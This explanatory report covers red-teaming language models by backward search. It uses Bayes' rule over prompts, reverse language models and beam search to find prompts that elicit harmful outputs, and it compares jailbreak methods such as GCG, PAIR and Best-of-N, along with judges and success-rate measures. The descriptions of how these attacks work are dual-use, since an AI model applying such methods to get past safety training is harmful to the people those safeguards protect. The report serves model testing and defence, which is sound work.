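# Using backward language models to find the prompts that produce harmful outputs

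## The problem of finding a prompt from an output

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, adds one piece to the end, and repeats until the answer is complete. Backward search starts from an output, usually one the model's developers want to prevent, and generates prompts likely to lead to it. Developers can then work on the failure before a user comes across it.

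Engineers call the pieces of text tokens. A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens of thousands. The prompt, written x, is all the text that the model receives before it answers, including any instructions from the developer that the user does not see. The target output, written y, is the output whose possible causes a tester is looking for. Its probability given the prompt is a product over its tokens:

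P(y|x) = P(y₁|x) × P(y₂|x, y₁) × P(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose the prompt x is "The quick brown fox" and the output y is "jumps over". If the model gives "jumps" a probability of 0.9 and then "over" a probability of 0.95, y has a probability of 0.855. Computing this takes one pass through the model when the tester already has both x and y. The tester can't get from y back to x in the same way, because a model trained to predict next tokens gives only the probability of each token given the tokens before it. A tester could in principle compute P(y|x) for every x, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts alone.

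### Red-teaming and rare outputs

Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. At first people wrote the test prompts by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a second language model write them. It generated half a million conversation-opening questions, and a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher answered them. A classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

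At that rate a tester sees a failure about once every 27 questions. Other failures are much rarer, and an output with probability p takes 1/p tries on average. For *PosteriorBench*, a benchmark for methods that sample rare behaviours, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, so that a behaviour occurring once in 100,000 responses would still turn up about 500 times. Few testers can draw that many responses for every behaviour they worry about. In *HarmBench*, a collection of 510 harmful behaviours for comparing attacks and defences, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that testing by hand cannot cover the full range of unusual situations a model may meet.

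Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If query i has probability pᵢ of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one of n queries does so is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If the probability is one in a million for every query, a test of 1,000 queries would miss the behaviour 99.9% of the time, but a day with a million queries would have about a 63% chance of producing it at least once.

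An output can be rare because even obvious prompts seldom produce it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 plainly harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the model was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An output can also be rare because the prompts that produce it are rare, even if it follows from them half the time. Resampling familiar requests does not help in that case, so the tester has to find a prompt that produces the output.

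### Forward search

Forward search is the name used here for methods that propose prompts, run the target model (the model under test) on them, and keep or improve the ones that elicit the target output. It has several main families:

- Generating and testing, as Perez and colleagues did it, means having a language model write many prompts and keeping those whose outputs a classifier flags.
- Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, replaces tokens in the prompt one at a time, using the model's gradients (estimates of how each change would affect the probability of the target output) to shortlist the replacements worth trying.
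- Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), from Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, has an attacker model rewrite the prompt again and again in the light of the target model's last reply and its score.
- Best-of-N, from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, makes random changes to a request, such as shuffling or capitalising letters, until one version works or the budget of N versions runs out.

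GCG needs access to the model's internals, whereas the other methods need only its replies. This access lets GCG measure its progress, because the probability of a fixed string shifts slightly with every token that changes. Replies alone often show only success or failure. Xun and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that either tries to hack a website or does not. In that case, a thousand failures in a row give almost no information about where to search next.

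### Bayes' rule for prompts

Bayes' rule, a basic identity of probability theory, turns the forward probabilities round. Imagine drawing a prompt at random from everything that users type, and running the model on it. The probability of drawing x and then getting y is P(x) × P(y|x). The same number is also the probability of getting y at all, times the probability that x was the prompt behind it, or P(y) × P(x|y). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(y) gives

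P(x|y) = P(y|x) P(x) / P(y).

P(x) is the prior, the probability of the prompt before anyone has seen the output. P(y|x) is the likelihood, the probability of the output once the prompt is given. P(x|y) is the posterior, the probability of each prompt once the output is known. The remaining term, P(y), is a sum over all possible prompts, which no one can compute. But it is the same for every x, so it drops out when a tester compares one prompt with another:

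P(x|y) ∝ P(y|x) P(x).

It is therefore easy to compare two given prompts, but hard to sample good candidates from the posterior. Backward search methods approximate this sampling, for instance with reverse models, which learn to predict the previous token.

The prior can mean how often people type a prompt, which a developer can estimate from usage logs. Without logs, researchers usually substitute the probability that a language model gives to the prompt as text. This probability shrinks with every added token, so they often report perplexity, which corrects for length. For a prompt of n tokens, the perplexity is P(x)^(−1/n). It is 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1 given the ones before it, and 10,000 if every token has a probability of 0.0001, however long the prompt is. Fluent text has lower perplexity than gibberish, but low perplexity is no evidence that anybody types the prompt,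 since no user will ever enter most fluent sentences.

### Three prompts for one output

Suppose a museum's astronomy chatbot sometimes replies, "The moon is made of green cheese," and only three prompts can lead to this reply. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Prompt | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Tell me about the moon." | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | about 2/3 |
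| B: "Finish the old joke about what the moon is made of." | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.0000005 | about 1/3 |
| C: a string of gibberish | 10⁻¹² | 0.99 | about 10⁻¹² | under one in a million |

To get the posterior column, we divide each product by the sum of all three products, about 0.0000015. Prompt A hardly ever produces the sentence, but visitors use it so often that it accounts for most of the cases. Over a billion prompts, the museum should expect about 1,000 cheese replies from A, 500 from B and none from C.

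Which prompt a tester should look for depends on what the tester wants to know, and people often confuse the different aims. If the aim is to produce the sentence as reliably as possible, the answer is C. GCG looks for this kind of prompt, since it maximises the likelihood without using the prior. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) argue in *BayesPrompt* that leaving out the prior leads to pseudoprompts, strings that read as gibberish but make a model produce the target output. They ran GCG on 371 answers from a set of trivia questions. Its prompts were far less fluent than the original human questions, but often made the answers more probable. One of the prompts that yielded the answer "Sebastian Vettel" was a jumble of code fragments and stray words, including "Batman" and "driver". A pseudoprompt reveals something about the model, and an attacker could use it, but an ordinary visitor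 to the museum would never type it.

Someone who finds the cheese sentence in a log and wants to know which prompt probably led to it needs the posterior, which puts the odds of A to B at two to one. A developer can also use the posterior as a list of what to repair, ordered by how many bad replies each repair would prevent.

A third aim is to find natural prompts that elicit the output reliably, and only B qualifies. Perez and colleagues had a similar aim when they required test cases in well-formed language, representative of failures that users may encounter. To find B, the tester has to set a minimum prior, such as one in ten million, and search for the prompt with the highest likelihood among those that meet it. Simply adding the prior to the search objective, by maximizing P(y|x) P(x), would return A instead.

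Another question is how many prompts to find. *Active Attacks* (2025), which trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning, treats red-teaming as a "diversity-seeking" problem, in which the attacker should produce many kinds of successful prompt.

Optimising for success strongly favours prompts of a single kind. When Perez and colleagues trained a question-writing model to maximise offensive replies, more than 40% of its questions elicited one, but 78% contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" A method with a high success rate can therefore have poor coverage, meaning that it finds only a small share of the prompts that elicit a behaviour.

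### How many tries it takes

Let a be the chance that one try succeeds. N independent tries all fail with probability (1 − a)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − a)^N.

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) applies the formula to backward search in which a surrogate model, rather than the target model, generates the candidate prompts. In this setting, *a* is the probability that a prompt drawn from the surrogate works on the target.

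Suppose the tester in the museum example wants to find B. A draw from the posterior is B one time in three, so the tester needs eight draws to have at least a 95% chance of finding it. A draw from the prior is B one time in a million, so the tester would need about 3 million draws for the same chance.

The tester has to run the candidates on the target model to find out that B is the reliable prompt. The list alone doesn't show this, because most of the eight draws will be A, which is a likely cause of the sentence but very rarely produces it. Ten runs of B have a 99.9% chance of producing the sentence at least once, while ten runs of A have a 0.1% chance. There are only three different prompts, so the test takes at most thirty runs.

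The check matters even more in practice, because nobody can sample from the exact posterior. A surrogate model may highly rate a prompt that fails to produce the output from the target. Forward search has a similar problem, because a prompt may have worked once by luck. When Hughes and colleagues reran prompts that Best-of-N had found, they got a harmful reply only about 20% of the time.

The count of eight draws also excludes the computation needed to build the sampler. Xun and colleagues measured this computation on an easier problem, sampling rare responses to a fixed prompt from a small model. They scored each sampler on coverage and on realism, meaning whether it avoids examples that are very unlikely under the true posterior. A sampler that always returned B would be fairly realistic but would have poor coverage, because it would never return A. Methods that need little computation,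 such as writing a special instruction for the model, stopped improving after about 100,000 runs. Fine-tuning the model on genuine examples caught up with them after about a million runs and kept improving, but it requires first finding those examples by brute force. Xun and colleagues conclude that sampling the posterior accurately with little computation remains an open problem.

### Judges and success rates

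So far y has been one exact sentence, but a tester may instead describe a behaviour in words. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) distinguishes these two cases. Its example of an exact string is "over the lazy dog", which a prompt can elicit by giving the start of the familiar sentence or by telling the model to repeat the phrase. The likelihood of an exact string is a single product of token probabilities. A huge number of possible outputs would fit a behaviour such as "states a falsehood about the moon", and its likelihood is the sum of their probabilities. Bayes' rule still holds, but the tester now has to estimate the likelihood by sampling replies and deciding which ones show the behaviour.

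Whether the target is an exact string or a harmful behaviour affects the results. Zou and colleagues got the model Vicuna to reproduce 88 of 100 target strings exactly and to exhibit 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. A string can also be too narrow a target, since a model may have many other ways of giving the same harmful answer.

A judge, usually another language model or a trained classifier, reads the prompt and the reply and decides whether the reply counts as harmful. Judges make mistakes. Chao and colleagues compared six of them with the majority vote of three experts on 100 examples. GPT-4 did best, agreeing with the experts 88% of the time. They nevertheless chose Llama Guard, which missed 47% of the harmful replies, because it wrongly flagged only 7% of the others and anyone could rerun it.

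Judges also differ in what they count as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which five had developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none. It then applied eight evaluators from this literature to the same 1,040 replies. All eight agreed on 928 replies, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They split over the other 112, which included most of the replies that a human annotator had counted as successes (39 of 48).

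The usual summary figure is the attack success rate. In this report, it means the share of tested harmful behaviours that at least one prompt elicits, as scored by a judge. Mazeika and colleagues instead define it as the share of individual prompts that succeed. If a method tries 100 prompts on each of ten behaviours and only one works for each behaviour, the rate is 100% under the first definition and 1% under the second.

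Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that a jailbreak's measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is judged. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. Many of the supposed successes were useless. For one target model, 31 of 50 replies merely translated the request back into English.

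More tries also raise the success rate, even if the method is no better. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with a 1% chance of success per try, at least one of 90 tries will succeed about 60% of the time. The same formula applies to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as harmful, 100 harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged reply by hand to catch these errors.

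When behaviours differ in difficulty, putting their average chance of success into the formula overestimates the attack success rate. Suppose each try has a 50% chance of success for half of the behaviours and a 0.1% chance for the rest. After ten tries, the attack will have succeeded on nearly all of the easy behaviours and almost none of the hard ones, so the success rate will be about 50%. The formula would predict 94% from the average chance of 25%. Hughes and colleagues found similarly slow growth, close to a power law, over thousands of tries. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law and derives its shape from the spread of success rates across prompts.

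## Training language models to predict text backwards

A reverse language model predicts the text that came before a passage, whereas an ordinary language model (a forward model) predicts only what comes next. Someone who finds "The moon is made of green cheese" in a chatbot's log could use a reverse model to generate text that might have come before it. Developers can build a reverse model with ordinary tools because almost nothing changes except the order of the training text.

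### Flipping the tokens

Take the training text "What is the moon made of? Green cheese." and suppose that every word and punctuation mark is one token. A forward model trains on the tokens in this order. For a reverse model, the developer splits the text into tokens as usual and then flips the sequence:

. cheese Green ? of made moon the is What

The flip moves whole tokens, so "cheese" keeps its spelling. The developer also puts a start marker at the front of the flipped sequence so that the model has something to predict the final full stop from. The developer then trains a standard network on many of these sequences with the standard loss, which penalises low probabilities for the actual next token. In a flipped text, the next token is the one that came just before the current token in the original.

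Let x₁, x₂, …, x_T be the tokens of a whole text, prompt and answer included. A forward model learns P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), and a reverse model learns

P(x_t | x_{t+1}, …, x_T).

To generate a prompt, the tester reverses the order of the tokens in the target output and feeds them to the reverse model. If the output is "Green cheese.", the model receives ". cheese Green" and might add "?", "of", "made", "moon", "the", "is" and "What", which reads "What is the moon made of?" when flipped back. Another run on the same output might produce a question about sandwiches. The product of the new tokens' probabilities is the model's estimate of P(x|y), where x is the prompt and y the output. A reverse model therefore samples directly from an approximate posterior over prompts.

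One example is LEDOM (Yin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a pair of reverse models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Given a closing sentence in which a man called Mike leaves his job to start a business, LEDOM wrote a backstory in which Mike was the first college graduate in his family and had a good job but did not want to do it for life. It also wrote a word problem about a cat that loves eggs from a worked solution that multiplies three eggs a day by seven days. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate what LEDOM can do, so the examples don't show how often it succeeds.

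### The same entropy in both directions

In theory, predicting text backwards is no harder than predicting it forwards. Imagine a language with only three texts, each two tokens long: "green tea" with probability 1/2, "green cheese" with probability 1/4 and "blue cheese" with probability 1/4. A perfect forward model gives "green" a probability of 3/4 and then "cheese" a probability of 1/3, so "green cheese" gets a probability of 1/4. A perfect reverse model gives "cheese" a probability of 1/2 and then "green" a probability of 1/2, which also makes 1/4.

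Entropy measures the average uncertainty of these predictions. To calculate it, we take the negative logarithm of each text's probability and average the results, weighting each text by how often it occurs. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit.

| Direction | First prediction | Second prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | green or blue: 0.81 bits | tea or cheese: 0.69 bits | 1.5 bits |
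| Reverse | tea or cheese: 1 bit | green or blue: 0.5 bits | 1.5 bits |

The individual predictions differ in difficulty, but the totals agree because both directions use the chain rule to split up the same joint probability. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* that the total is the same for any fixed order of the tokens, even a scrambled one. This result depends on the start marker, because without it a forward model never predicts the first token and a reverse model never predicts the last, so their totals cover different tokens.

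A language model's average loss is the entropy of the text plus a penalty for the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The entropy is the same in both directions, so if a forward and a reverse model have different losses on the same text, the one with the higher loss has learned the text's probabilities less well.

### The measured gap

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, trained pairs of models that differed only in the direction of prediction. Both models in the main pair had 405 million parameters and a context length of 256 tokens. On English web text, the forward model reached an average loss of 2.88 nats per token (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and the reverse model 2.902, a difference of 0.76%. On French, the losses were 2.788 and 2.862, a difference of 2.65%. The reverse model's perplexity was 18.2 in English,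 compared with 17.8 for the forward model, and 17.5 in French, compared with 16.2.

The gap was close to zero for the smallest models and grew with model size. A positive figure means the reverse model had the higher loss.

| Parameters | Gap in English | Gap in French |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | −0.33% | +0.15% |
| 22 million | +0.11% | +1.49% |
| 55.6 million | +0.26% | +1.64% |
| 162 million | +0.49% | +2.07% |
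| 405 million | +0.76% | +2.65% |

The gap also grew as the researchers raised the context length from 16 tokens to 512. With a context of only two tokens, both models would learn only how often each pair of tokens occurs, which is equally easy in either direction. The growth therefore suggests that the asymmetry comes from connections between distant parts of a text. Papadopoulos and colleagues found a forward advantage in all eleven languages they tested, including Turkish, Vietnamese, Arabic and Tagalog, though its size varied considerably. Older kinds of network also showed the advantage once they were large enough. Using a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) built from reversed text did not change the gap.

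Other groups have also found that reverse models do slightly worse than forward ones. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Reversal Blessing*, trained models of 2 billion and 8 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens, mostly of educational web text, and the reverse models' losses were 2.1% to 2.4% higher. Luo and colleagues trained 27 smaller models on neuroscience papers, with every model processing identical texts. Forward models did slightly better than reverse models, and the gap grew with model size. Models trained on tokens in a fixed scrambled order did far worse than either. Reversed text keeps neighbouring words together, and networks can evidently learn it almost as well as ordinary text. A gap of 2% is also small compared with the effect of model size, since Papadopoulos and colleagues note that larger reverse models typically beat smaller forward ones.

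### Multiplying primes

Predicting text can take more computation in one direction than the other, even when the entropy is equal. To show this, Papadopoulos and colleagues trained models on strings that contained two prime numbers below 100,000 followed by their product. A forward model cannot predict the primes, but it can multiply them to get the product. A backward model starts with the product and must factor it to predict the primes, and no fast general method for factoring is known on ordinary computers.

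Each string carries 17.64 nats of entropy in either direction. The forward model's loss was 22.2 nats per string. It predicted the primes as well as possible, and the extra 4.55 nats came from imperfect multiplication. The reverse model's loss was about 30 nats. Of that, 21.56 came from the product, almost 4 more than necessary, and 8.41 from the larger prime, which a perfect model would have worked out from the product with no loss. The smaller prime added only 0.02 nats, because the model had learned to divide the product by the larger prime.

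Luo and colleagues object that the experiment reverses the logic of a task instead of the order of its tokens. This seems mistaken, since the two models read the same strings in opposite directions.

In a related test, Zhang and colleagues examined whether a reverse model may struggle with multiplication because several pairs of numbers can have the same product, or because any right answer is hard to compute. They trained models on four-digit multiplication and had them choose between four candidate products. The forward model was right 99.8% of the time. The reverse model, which chose the product that made the factors most probable, was right 59.7% of the time. It still scored only 60.9% when it had to predict one factor from the product and the other factor, a task with a single right answer. Difficulty of computation is therefore the likelier explanation in this case.

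Most text contains no factoring problems, so the cause of the gap in natural language is still unknown. Papadopoulos and colleagues propose that a simple rule for producing later text from earlier text often has a complicated inverse. People pass language on by speaking it forwards, so rules that are simple in that direction would spread more easily. They support this with experiments on artificial languages made of bits, where forward models adapted slightly better than backward models to small changes in a simple forward rule.

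Yin and colleagues offer another explanation, that the text before a token is on average more informative about it than the text after it. This can't hold for whole texts, because by the chain rule the tokens' uncertainties add up to the same total in both directions. But a network of limited size can use the information more easily in one direction than in the other.

### Whether the loss is blind to direction

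Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, argues on purely theoretical grounds that the standard training loss doesn't favor either direction of text. If we reverse all the training text and relabel tokens and positions to match, the loss stays the same. Sahasrabudhe concludes that any preference for one direction in a model's reasoning must come from the data or from later training, and predicts that matched forward and reverse training runs will have indistinguishable learning curves.

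The central claim is compatible with the measured gap. The loss formula favours neither direction, and the lowest possible loss is the same in both, but one direction can still be harder for a network to learn. Sahasrabudhe similarly distinguishes the entropy of language, which is the same in both directions, from its statistical patterns, which differ.

However, the prediction about learning curves conflicts with the measurements, and it does not follow from the proof. The proof reverses both the text and the network's causal mask, which hides the tokens still to be predicted. The network therefore makes exactly the same predictions as before, such as "cheese" after "green". A real reverse model keeps the original mask and reverses only the text, so it has to learn a different task, such as predicting "green" from "cheese".

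One experiment seems to support the prediction. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter network from scratch on text in both directions and reported almost identical loss curves. However, a difference of 1% or 2% would be hard to see on such a plot. They also found large differences between individual texts, more than half of which were easier to predict backwards. Books and scientific papers showed this tendency more strongly than web pages did.

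### Ways to obtain a reverse model

The most expensive way to get a backward language model is to train one from scratch. Yin and colleagues trained LEDOM this way on 435 billion tokens, of which 284 billion were general text, 102 billion mathematics and 48 billion computer code. They used 64 high-end processors and trained forward models on the same data for comparison.

The 7-billion-parameter LEDOM did worse than its forward counterpart on standard tests. It scored 62.4% against 67.1% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, and 39.1% against 57.3% on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. On a programming test, it solved 1.2% of the problems against 13.4%. These tests put a reverse model at a disadvantage because it receives the question first and has to generate the answer. In normal reading order, the answer then comes before the question,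 which is rare in real text. Generating a prompt from an output is a more natural task for a reverse model.

Zhang and colleagues tested their reverse models in this more natural direction. For each multiple-choice question, the model selected the answer that made the question most probable. The reverse models scored higher than the forward ones on four of eleven benchmarks. At 8 billion parameters, the reverse model scored 31.7% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 25.0% for the forward model. On HellaSwag, it scored 49.2%, compared with the forward model's 71.6%.

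A developer can also train one network on both directions, so that a single model supplies both P(y|x) and P(x|y). Fine-tuning an existing forward model on flipped text takes much less compute. When Yu and colleagues did this with Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the model's loss on reversed text began high and fell rapidly, but stayed above its loss on forward text. Nando Tezoh and colleagues fine-tuned a model of only 1 billion parameters on flipped pairs of questions and answers, using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The resulting model specializes in turning short answers into trivia questions.

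The method that needs the fewest resources involves no training. A tester shows an ordinary forward model the output and asks what question would have led to it. The model still writes from left to right, but the output is now part of its prompt.

Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) compared several of these approaches in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, using models from Google's PaLM 2 family. They call the models time-reversed language models (TRLMs). TRLM-Ba was trained from scratch on flipped text, while TRLM-Fo is a forward model instructed to guess the question. TRLM-FoBa was trained on both orders and can work in either.

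In the main test, Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 generated 16 answers to each of 805 questions. Each TRLM picked the answer that made the question most probable, and a judge model compared this answer with one from GPT-4. The table shows the share of comparisons that the TRLM's pick won, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Method of choosing the answer | Probability used | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
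| TRLM-Ba | question given answer | 32.4% |
| TRLM-FoBa, reverse order | question given answer | 31.2% |
| TRLM-FoBa, forward order | question given answer | 30.6% |
| TRLM-Fo | question given answer | 29.2% |
| Gemini's own probabilities | answer given question | 27.1% |
| No choice, a single answer | none | 24.4% |
| Separate forward model | answer given question | 24.3% |

Most of the improvement came from scoring the question given the answer, rather than the reverse. TRLM-Fo, which does this, had a win rate 4.9 points higher than the separate forward model, though both read from left to right. Training on flipped text, as in TRLM-Ba, added another 3.3 points, but this gain is less certain. Without the correction for length, TRLM-Ba led TRLM-Fo by only 24.4% to 22.7%, and each figure has a reported error of about 1.2 points.

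Flipped training did not always help. In a search for passages that answer web queries, TRLM-Ba placed 70.3% of the relevant passages among its top four, and TRLM-Fo placed 56.4%. On a collection of medical papers, TRLM-Fo scored 48.1 out of 100 for ranking quality, compared with 43.2 for TRLM-Ba. A forward model that scored the paper given the query reached only 3.9.

The chain rule explains why direction has a large effect. The uncertainty of the question plus that of the answer given the question equals the uncertainty of the answer plus that of the question given the answer. So if answers are longer and more varied than questions, it must be easier to guess the question from the answer than the answer from the question. For example, a long medical paper narrows down the queries it could answer, but a short query determines almost none of the paper's wording. The advantage disappears for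 a very short target output such as "Yes.", which could follow a huge number of prompts.

Yin and colleagues used LEDOM in a similar way to choose between solutions to mathematics problems, combining its score with the forward model's. The accuracy of one forward model rose from 78.0% to 80.8% on a set of 500 problems. On a harder set of only 30 competition problems, it rose from 16.7% to 23.3%, which is two more problems solved.

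All these experiments test how well a model scores existing questions. A model that does this well may still be poor at writing new ones. Yerram and colleagues also had their models generate questions, for use in a safety filter.

### What a reverse model learns

A reverse model learns which text tends to come before other text in its training data. If the data are web pages, it approximates

P_web(x|y) ∝ P_web(y|x) P_web(x).

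A tester, by contrast, wants to know which prompts make the target model produce the output, so the likelihood should be P_target(y|x). The prior should describe what users type, and web pages are a poor guide to that. When Yin and colleagues gave LEDOM the line about becoming death, the destroyer of worlds, it produced an account of the first atomic bomb test and of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer recalling the passage. Text like this precedes the quotation in books and articles, but few people would type it into a chatbot.

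The difference in likelihood can be more serious. Suppose a fault in fine-tuning makes the museum's chatbot reply that the moon is made of green cheese whenever a visitor mentions Tuesday. A reverse model trained on web pages would propose jokes and proverbs about the moon, and would have almost no chance of finding the fault, because nothing on the web connects Tuesdays with green cheese. It would be more likely to find a failure that the target model had learned from similar web pages.

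Safety training causes the opposite mismatch. On the web, instructions often follow a plain request for them, so a reverse model rates that request as a likely prompt. A target model trained to refuse the request will seldom give the instructions. A reverse model trained on the target's prompts and replies could learn how the target responds, but the tester would first have to collect enough examples of the target giving harmful replies.

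Without such data, the target model has to check the reverse model's suggestions. Nando Tezoh and colleagues built this check into their method. Their reverse model supplied only the first guess at a question, which was fluent but did not always make the answer probable. They then made small random edits to the guess and used the forward model's value of P(y|x) P(x) to decide which to keep.

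## Searching for prompts with a reverse model

Testers can generate candidate prompts with a reverse model and use the target model's probabilities to decide which to keep. Pfau, Infanger and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models*, appear to have been the first to search this way for prompts that produce toxic text, using a model trained on reversed tokens.

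Pfau and colleagues used a reverse model with 160 million parameters. The target was Pythia-160m, a forward model of about the same size from an open family that the research group EleutherAI built for experiments. They gave the reverse model a toxic statement and had it generate text likely to come before the statement. They call this text, the prompt x, a prefix. Anyone can download a reverse version of Pythia-160m from Hugging Face, where its publisher, afterless, demonstrates it on the harmless line "but I told him, the cheese was the best".

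### Beam search with two models

Pfau and colleagues used the reverse model to guide a beam search, which builds several prompts in parallel and keeps only the best few after each step. The simplified example below uses invented numbers. The target output is "green cheese", and the search keeps two partial prompts at a time.

1. The reverse model suggests words that could come just before the output, such as "of", "like" and "with".
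2. The forward model computes the probability of "green cheese" after each word. Suppose it is one in a million after "of", three in ten million after "like" and one in ten million after "with". The search drops "with".
3. The reverse model suggests words to put before the two survivors, which gives "made of", "piece of" and "smells like". The forward model scores these longer prompts, and the search again keeps the best two.
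4. These steps repeat until the prompts reach a chosen length. One of them might end up as "The moon is made of".

At each position in the prompt, the reverse model proposes a handful of plausible words, so the forward model doesn't have to score the whole vocabulary. The forward model ranks these candidates by P(y|x), the probability of the output given the prompt. The aim is to find natural prompts that reliably elicit the output, which is what a tester usually wants.

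A beam search can miss good prompts because it never returns to a word it has dropped. If "with" had led to the best prompt, the search above would have missed it. The surviving prompts also tend to resemble each other because they share the same few endings. A tester who wants varied prompts therefore has to add some randomness or start from many different outputs.

### Results on Pythia and Llama 2

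Pfau and colleagues compared their method with GCG, a gradient-based search that replaces tokens one at a time. Their prefixes made toxic statements more probable under Pythia-160m than GCG's did, even though GCG directly maximises that probability. GCG can get stuck at a prompt that no single replacement improves, and a reverse model may lead the search to better prompts from the start.

Pfau and colleagues also point out that their method needs no gradients, and therefore no access to the target's weights. But it does need the probability the target assigns to a chosen piece of text, which many commercial chatbots do not provide.

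The prefixes found for Pythia were also more likely than GCG's to elicit toxic responses from Meta's Llama 2. A plausible reason is that readable text relies on language patterns that both models learned, while gibberish depends more on one model's quirks. This comparison is only relative, however, so the prefixes could still fail on Llama 2 most of the time.

Pfau and colleagues conclude that reverse models efficiently find natural-language prompts despite "the inherent difficulty of reverse prediction". That difficulty is slight for a model of this size, judging by the small gap in training loss that Papadopoulos and colleagues measured between forward and reverse models.

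The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its target, Pythia-160m, was so unlike a modern chatbot. Pythia-160m continues text and was not trained to answer questions or refuse requests, so there was no mismatch between web text and a safety-trained target. A chatbot also receives developer instructions and markers between turns, which a reverse model would not learn from ordinary web pages.

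Larger reverse models now exist, such as LEDOM from Yin and colleagues, but it is unclear whether one would beat forward search on a safety-trained target. Li and colleagues address the mismatch by training a model to write prompts for the specific target.

*PTP* (2026) reconstructs prompts with a reverse model, then runs the forward model on each one. It accepts a reply that means the same as the original, even if the wording differs.

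### Dividing by the prior

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues generated prompts from unsafe replies in *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation* (2022), a year before Pfau and colleagues' work. Their "reverse language model" reads the reply and then writes the user's message, with the tokens of both in their normal order.

They began with 14,302 messages that drew unsafe replies at least half the time from each of three chatbots, Blender, DialoGPT and Plato2. They fine-tuned a copy of DialoGPT to guess such messages from the replies. For every original message, they gave this model one reply from each chatbot, generating 42,906 new messages in total. Of these, 22,069 (51%) also drew unsafe replies at least half the time from all three chatbots. This shows that backward generation can work well on harmful text, although the generator had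 learned from thousands of messages already known to draw unsafe replies.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also wanted to make the generated messages more effective. A model that guesses the prompt from the output approximates P(x|y), which favours common prompts even if they rarely lead to the output. By Bayes' rule, dividing by the prior corrects for this:

P(x|y) / P(x) = P(y|x) / P(y).

Since P(y) is the same for every prompt, a higher ratio means a higher likelihood of the reply. To obtain the ratio, the researchers trained another language model to estimate P(x), the probability of the prompt without the reply. They then raised the probability of words that the reply makes more likely, and set the strength of this correction by hand.

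The three prompts for the museum chatbot's green-cheese reply show why the correction needs a limit. Prompt A, the ordinary question about the moon, has a posterior of 2/3 and a prior of 0.01, which gives a ratio of about 67. The ratio is about 333,000 for prompt B, the request to finish the old joke, and about 660,000 for prompt C, the gibberish. Moderate division by the prior moves B ahead of A, but full division puts C first.

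### Why likelihood alone leads to gibberish

Pseudoprompts like C arise partly because almost all possible strings are gibberish. If fluent text allows about 20 reasonable choices for each token, only about 10¹³ of the roughly 10⁴⁷ ten-token strings are fluent, so gibberish outnumbers fluent text by about 10³⁴ to one. Even if only a tiny fraction of the gibberish makes the target output more likely, a search based only on likelihood will probably find some that does so better than any natural question.

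Nando Tezoh and colleagues describe the search for the prompt with the highest P(y|x) as an ill-posed problem, since nothing in it requires the answer to be language. In *BayesPrompt*, they add the prior and minimise

−log P(y|x) − log P(x).

The first term is small when the prompt makes the output probable, and the second is small when the prompt is fluent. If one prompt has a prior 1,000 times higher than another and a likelihood 100 times lower, it is therefore preferred by a factor of ten. Fluency can easily outweigh effectiveness, especially when the output is only a few tokens long.

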